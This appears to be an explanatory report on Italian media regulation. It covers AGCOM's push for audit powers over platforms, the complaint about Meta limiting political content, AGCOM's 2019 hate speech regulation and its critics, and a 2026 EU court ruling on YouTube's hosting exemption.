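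Stazi's first point is compatible with AGCOM's findings, because a better service in return for data is still an exchange. His second is a serious objection to part of the interim report. AGCOM had admitted that "we still know too little" about how companies collect and use data, yet it recommended regulating data in advance, and possibly the related algorithms. The objection is much weaker against an audit, which would show how an algorithm works without controlling what it displays.

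Laura Bononcini of Facebook said that the news feed reflected people's own activity and that the company wanted to help them find high-quality information. She said Facebook would make political advertising more transparent and did not oppose regulation on principle, but she thought self-regulation had worked "pretty well so far". In May, however, AGCOM had found the company's answers about the election incomplete.

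### The call for audit and inspection powers

At the Turin book fair on 9 May 2019, Nicita presented *Big Data*, the book he had written with Delmastro for the publisher Il Mulino. He argued that personal data have a "political value" as well as a commercial one, because campaigners can use them to send people messages designed to influence their opinions or reinforce their existing outlook.

Nicita wanted independent bodies, such as the authorities for competition and pluralism, to have at least the power to audit and inspect the economic use of data. AGCOM's *Pluralismo e big data, Nicita, "L'autoregolazione non basta, serve inspection e audit* includes this demand in its headline, along with his view that self-regulation is not enough. In October 2017 he had asked for independent observers of self-regulation, but now he wanted authorities to be given legal powers quickly.

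If a platform announced that it had halved the number of times users see false stories, AGCOM could only ask it questions under self-regulation. With inspection powers, AGCOM could check how the company had defined a false story and examine its records to see whether the figure was right.

Like Nicita, commissioner Martusciello wanted more than voluntary commitments. In January 2018, a week before the roundtable adopted its election guidelines, a Key4biz headline quoted him as saying that the new digital landscape needed suitable rules.

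Later in 2019 Nicita's demand became a joint position of AGCM, AGCOM and the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, which published recommendations after about forty hearings with companies and experts. They considered the existing institutions broadly adequate to protect competition and personal data, but found pluralism harder to protect. Competition between news outlets could not guarantee pluralism, because people tend to choose information that confirms what they already think.

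The sixth recommendation called for legislation empowering the authorities responsible for pluralism to audit and inspect both the use of profiling to select information and the results of platforms' own rules on removing false information and hate speech. No verifiable reports on those results existed. The authorities also wanted users of the global platforms to be able to choose how much profiling to accept. The document does not list who drafted each recommendation, but the sixth uses the same terms as Nicita's speech.

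An audit would not solve the whole problem. If people seek out views like their own, an inspector may find nothing wrong with the algorithm. AGCOM could compare a party's television airtime with the share the law required, but there is no agreed standard for how varied a person's news should be. Inspectors could therefore find out what a platform was doing more easily than they could judge whether it was doing too little for pluralism.

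In *Pluralismo e democrazia nella società digitale*, slides he wrote for the research foundation Astrid after leaving AGCOM, Nicita still lists "audit-inspection" among the open issues, alongside transparency and the line between harmful and illegal content. He adds, in capital letters, that disinformation travels through the mainstream media too.

### The Digital Services Act and the complaint against Meta

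The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 introduced much of what Nicita had asked for. Very large platforms must undergo an independent audit every year, and the European Commission can inspect them and demand explanations of their algorithms. The Act also gives approved researchers a right to access data.

A 2023 law made AGCOM Italy's Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority for the Act, according to AGCOM's *Relazione annuale dell'Autorità per le Garanzie nelle Comunicazioni ai sensi dell'articolo 55*. The Commission, however, has the main role in supervising the largest platforms. Nicita had wanted independent authorities like his own to have these powers, but the Commission received most of them over the companies that mattered most to him.

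In 2024, Leonardo Cecchi, a political activist, complained to AGCOM that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had been limiting the visibility of political content since 2021. Forty-three politicians from both the governing coalition and the opposition signed the complaint. They alleged that an AI system analysed posts and determined how widely they were shown, which could distort competition between parties, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *'Meta restricts political content on social media': parties file complaint with Agcom*.

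AGCOM's council considered the complaint on 22 May, less than three weeks before the European elections. AGCOM's rules for those elections required platforms to take "every useful initiative" to protect pluralism and the impartiality of information, firmer language than in the 2018 guidelines. The council asked Meta for information, with one commissioner abstaining. It also decided unanimously to pass the complaint and Meta's reply to the Commission, which had opened proceedings against the company on 30 April. AGCOM's *Inviata a Meta richiesta di osservazioni sull'informazione politica* (2024) does not mention any inspection by AGCOM itself.

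Giglietto (2026), in *A Pretty Blunt Approach*, later provided independent evidence by analysing more than 2.5 million Facebook posts by Italian politicians and extremist accounts from 2021 to 2025. He used statistical methods to find when their reach changed abruptly and compared those dates with Meta's announcements. Average views per post for re-elected members of parliament fell from about 53,000 to 15,000, a drop of 72 per cent. After Meta reversed the policy in January 2025, average views recovered to 65 per cent of their original level.

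The fall and the partial recovery fit the policy well, although public interest in politics also changes after an election. The effects in Italy began about ten months before the date Meta announced for introducing the policy worldwide. Extremist accounts lost some views per post but posted so much more often that their total weekly reach rose.

This strongly supports Nicita's view that outsiders need to check what platforms do. It doesn't show that algorithms polarise people, because Giglietto measured how often posts appeared on screens, not what users thought. The harm is also different, since AGCOM worried in 2017 about feeds that gave people too much of the politics they agreed with, while Meta's policy gave them less politics altogether.

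Giglietto obtained his data through the Meta Content Library, a research tool that exists because of the Digital Services Act. Yet in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. Virkkunen (2026), in *Risposta della vicepresidente esecutiva Henna Virkkunen a nome della Commissione europea*, reports that the Commission's investigation into the demotion of political content was still open on 9 March 2026, almost two years after it began. Under the Act, national coordinators such as AGCOM can hold election roundtables with the platforms.

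## The 2019 hate speech regulation

Six days after Nicita called in Turin for audit powers, AGCOM's council adopted a regulation on hate speech for which he was rapporteur. He and Cardani signed the decision, *Delibera n. 157/19/CONS* (2019), on 15 May. The regulation covers broadcasters and video-sharing platforms, but it can lead to fines only for broadcasters.

### Why AGCOM acted

Italian law already required audiovisual services to respect human dignity and avoid incitement to hatred based on race, sex, religion or nationality. AGCOM issued guidance on this duty in 2016. On 6 February 2018, during the election campaign, it reminded broadcasters of the duty because its monitoring showed news programmes covering crimes by immigrants in a way that linked immigration with crime. The 2019 regulation was meant to make this guidance binding.

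AGCOM's *Relazione introduttiva* (2019), the report attached to the decision, gives several kinds of evidence:

- Immigration made up about 8 per cent of the topics on evening television during the campaign. Events in Macerata, where a gunman had shot at migrants, made up another 6 per cent, and fascism and anti-fascism 4 per cent. AGCOM considered these subjects closely linked and, taken together, the campaign's largest theme.
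- Migrants and refugees spoke in only 0.5 per cent of television news items, according to a 2017 study.
- Hate crimes recorded by OSCAD, a police observatory on discrimination, rose by 112 per cent from 2013 to 2017.
- Italians believed that immigrants made up more than 25 per cent of the population, when the real figure was 7 per cent.

This is good evidence that immigration dominated the campaign and that many Italians misjudged its scale, but much weaker evidence that television contributed to violence. Police figures depend partly on how many victims report crimes, and AGCOM itself wrote only of a "possible" causal link between hateful expressions and hate crimes.

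### What broadcasters must do

AGCOM's *Regolamento recante disposizioni in materia di rispetto della dignità umana* (2019) defines hate speech as content likely to spread or stir up hatred and discrimination, and to incite violence, against a particular group of people. Such content does this through stereotypes about characteristics such as ethnicity, territorial origin, religion, gender identity, sexual orientation or disability. The definition does not include the speaker's intention.

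Broadcasters must consider context in their news and entertainment programmes and be careful with generalisations that could create prejudice through expressions of hate, including headlines and captions that make one episode look like a pattern. A channel can report that police have arrested a Nigerian man, for example, but a caption presenting the case as typical of Nigerians could breach the rules. When judging a programme, AGCOM also considers whether it was live and how the presenter and other guests reacted to a hateful remark.

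AGCOM can investigate on its own initiative or after a report from an association that represents users or fights discrimination. It then has two procedures:

1. For an isolated breach, AGCOM hears the broadcaster's side, sends it a notice and announces this on its website.
2. For systematic or particularly serious breaches, it opens formal proceedings and gives the broadcaster up to 15 days to respond. If it confirms the breach, it orders the broadcaster not to repeat it. Only a broadcaster that disobeys the order faces a fine.

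One of the first cases concerned *Fuori del coro*, a programme on Mediaset's channel Rete 4. AGCOM monitored episodes from September and October 2019 and found misleading captions and remarks by presenters that improperly linked particular events with groups of people. Di Giorgi (2020), in *Agcom*, reports that the council found a breach on 27 February 2020 and sent the broadcaster a notice in the hope that it would comply. AGCOM did not impose a fine.

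### From the draft to the final text

Nicita had also been rapporteur for the consultation draft in *Delibera n. 25/19/CONS*, which AGCOM's council approved on 22 January 2019. The final text was considerably milder on broadcasters.

| | January draft | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of hate speech | Three alternatives | One definition |
| Duties on programme content | Detailed criteria | General principles |
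| Who could report a breach | Anyone with an interest | Associations only |
| Isolated breaches | No separate procedure | Notice to the broadcaster |
| Broadcaster's on-air statement admitting a breach | Possible | Dropped |
| Advisory body | Five experts | Dropped, with a role for the journalists' professional order |

Many respondents to the consultation had objected that the detailed criteria threatened editorial freedom. AGCOM removed the criteria from the regulation but repeated most of them, almost word for word, in the reasoning of its decision, as factors it could use to assess a broadcaster's conduct. It dropped entirely a duty to take particular care over any content that might merely feed prejudice, which could have applied to much ordinary reporting.

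### Video-sharing platforms

The regulation defines a video-sharing platform as a service that offers programmes or users' videos to the public and organises them, for instance with algorithms, but has no editorial responsibility for them. AGCOM undertook to promote codes of conduct for these platforms. The platforms' measures must counter content that violates human dignity, remove hate content, and include effective systems for identifying offences and those responsible. Every three months, platforms must report to AGCOM on their monitoring for hate content, including the methods and checks used.

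The regulation has no penalty for platforms that fail to report or that report poor results. AGCOM conceded that the law did not yet allow it to regulate content on these platforms. Broadcasters complained that they faced duties and sanctions while most hate speech spread online. This was a fair criticism of the overall result, although much of AGCOM's evidence concerned television.

AGCOM called the arrangement co-regulation because the regulator set the aims and the reporting schedule while companies wrote the measures. This formally went further than the 2018 election guidelines, which required no regular reports, but AGCOM still depended on the platforms' cooperation. In one passage of the decision, it described their codes as "self-regulation".

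The final text was slightly weaker on oversight than the draft, under which AGCOM was to identify forms of "supervision and verification" of the platforms' activities. It mentions co-regulation and awareness campaigns instead. AGCOM therefore still had no way to check what platforms reported, despite Nicita's call for audit powers.

### The public defence

AGCOM's press release of 23 May 2019, *Approvato il regolamento per il contrasto alle espressioni d’odio*, names Nicita as rapporteur but does not quote him. In it, AGCOM as a body defended the regulation as a response to stereotypes and to generalisations from single news stories, and presented co-regulation as a temporary solution until Italy adopted new EU rules.

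The authority also launched a campaign called #StopHateSpeech, with the slogan "There are many words, let's choose the right ones". According to Cronache di ordinario razzismo, an Italian website about racism, the campaign's central message was that free speech and hate speech are not in conflict.

Rules on hate speech can restrict expression. AGCOM itself wrote about balancing freedom of information against human dignity, which implies that the two can conflict. A regulator can arguably still act against incitement while leaving people free to criticise immigration policy, and AGCOM's report distinguishes legitimate debate about policy from generalisations about people. How well this protects free speech depends on how clearly the rules define what they forbid.

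### ARTICLE 19's objections

ARTICLE 19, an international organisation that defends freedom of expression, argued in its consultation response, *Commenti forniti nell’ambito della consultazione pubblica sullo schema di regolamento AGCOM* (2019), that the draft's three definitions created legal uncertainty. It distinguished three categories of hate speech: speech that international law requires states to prohibit, such as incitement to genocide; speech they may prohibit, such as threats against individuals; and offensive speech they must protect.

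ARTICLE 19 welcomed the narrower wording of AGCOM's single definition but still considered it vague, because AGCOM had not separated the three categories. AGCOM's main answer is that it assesses each case in context and follows the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. This helps with individual decisions, but broadcasters still do not know in advance what counts as hate speech. ARTICLE 19 also wanted a longer list of protected characteristics. AGCOM's definition includes "personal and social conditions", and in the reasoning of its decision AGCOM adds political affiliation and any other ground that could harm a person's rights.

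The legal basis was also disputed. According to ARTICLE 19, existing law let AGCOM issue warnings and fines only over programmes shown between 4 pm and 7 pm, when children have extra protection. AGCOM had answered a similar objection in its decision by citing its founding law of 1997, which allows it to fine anyone who disobeys its orders. On this view, the fine punishes disobedience of a specific order rather than the original broadcast, so AGCOM had to issue an order first. This gives broadcasters a clear warning before they risk a fine.

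The objections about platforms are stronger. ARTICLE 19 feared that broad requirements to detect and remove hate content could lead to general monitoring and censorship. It asked AGCOM to limit removal to speech that was serious enough, and to require platforms to notify users and let them appeal. AGCOM added none of these safeguards and did not respond to the request in its decision. The lack of penalties reduced the pressure on platforms to remove too much, but a user whose lawful video was removed had no remedy under the regulation.

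ARTICLE 19 made two further criticisms of how AGCOM would handle breaches by broadcasters:

- Individuals could not report breaches, even if they were the target. AGCOM's answer was that it could still act on its own initiative, but this leaves the decision to AGCOM or to an association willing to take up the complaint.
- AGCOM had not defined a "systematic" breach. The *Fuori del coro* case shows why this matters, since AGCOM found problems in episodes spread over two months and still only sent a notice.

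### The 2021 code and decision 37/23/CONS

The EU had revised its Audiovisual Media Services Directive in November 2018 and extended some duties to video-sharing platforms. Italy transposed it through a new audiovisual code, legislative decree 208 of 8 November 2021. Article 30 of the code bans audiovisual services from inciting violence or hatred against a group or its members. AGCOM can fine a breach €30,000 to €600,000 without first issuing an order.

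AGCOM implemented this article in *Delibera n. 37/23/CONS* (2023), for which Laura Aria was rapporteur. The council adopted it unanimously, according to Di Giorgi's *AGCOM approves the Regulation for the protection of fundamental human rights* (2023). The regulation left out a general definition of hate speech, after broadcasters objected that the draft definition went beyond the conduct banned by article 30.

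AGCOM kept the 2019 regulation alongside the new rules, for conduct that violates human dignity but falls outside article 30. Several respondents had warned that repealing it would leave a gap. AGCOM could immediately fine a broadcaster whose presenter urged viewers to attack migrants, but it would have to use the slower 2019 procedure if a programme repeatedly used misleading captions to portray migrants as criminals without inciting hatred or violence.

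### Platforms based in Ireland

The 2021 code also gave AGCOM powers over video-sharing platforms, but Google and Meta provide their services through companies in Ireland, and EU law gives the country where a company is based the main responsibility for supervising it. AGCOM's *Delibera n. 298/23/CONS* (2023) sets out what the authority can do about videos on such platforms that are aimed at the Italian public, judged, for example, by their language or audience.

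AGCOM can seek to restrict these videos to protect children or consumers, or to combat incitement to hatred and violations of human dignity. It must normally ask the platform's home country to act first. If that country does nothing or too little, AGCOM must notify it and the European Commission before taking its own measures. AGCOM can go directly to the platform only in urgent cases, and must then notify the country and the Commission as soon as possible.

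Even then, AGCOM can only have the content blocked for the Italian public. It cannot shut down the platform or require it to monitor everything users post. One respondent to the consultation argued that AGCOM should be able to restrict only illegal content, not content that is merely dangerous. AGCOM replied that Parliament had given it this power and that the Commission had found no conflict with EU law, but the Commission had also reminded Italy that its rules must be consistent with the Digital Services Act.

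### The Google judgment of July 2026

A separate case, about gambling advertising, shows when a platform can become liable for its users' videos. In July 2022 AGCOM fined Google Ireland €750,000 and ordered it to remove YouTube videos that violated Italy's ban on promoting online gambling. Their creator had a commercial partnership with Google and shared the revenue from advertisements shown before the videos.

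Google relied on the hosting exemption in the EU's e-commerce directive, which protects a company that stores users' content from liability for illegal material if it does not know about the material or removes it promptly after finding out. AGCOM argued that the exemption did not apply because the directive excludes gambling. The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, referred the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice.

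The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected AGCOM's argument on 16 July 2026, since hosting videos is a neutral activity even when some of them advertise gambling. But it held that a host keeps the exemption only if its role is purely technical, automatic and passive. Under *Piattaforme multimediali* (2026), a platform does not meet this condition if it examines a channel's main theme, its most viewed or most recent videos and their metadata before agreeing to a partnership. The platform then has concrete knowledge of what the videos are essentially about.

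A platform that automates its review can still lose the exemption. The Court reasoned that a company exercises control over content when it uses an algorithm to set the conditions for distributing it, such as its order of priority. This reasoning could apply well beyond partnerships, because large platforms routinely rank videos with algorithms. The case, however, involved a channel that Google had reviewed and a creator with whom it shared revenue. The Italian court still has to decide whether Google could reasonably have been unaware that the channel was mainly about gambling.

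The same reasoning could affect a partner channel that regularly publishes illegal hate speech, since the hosting exemption is not specific to gambling. It would be harder to apply, though, because a reviewer can usually tell from titles and metadata that a channel is about gambling, but often has to watch a video in full to judge whether it incites hatred.
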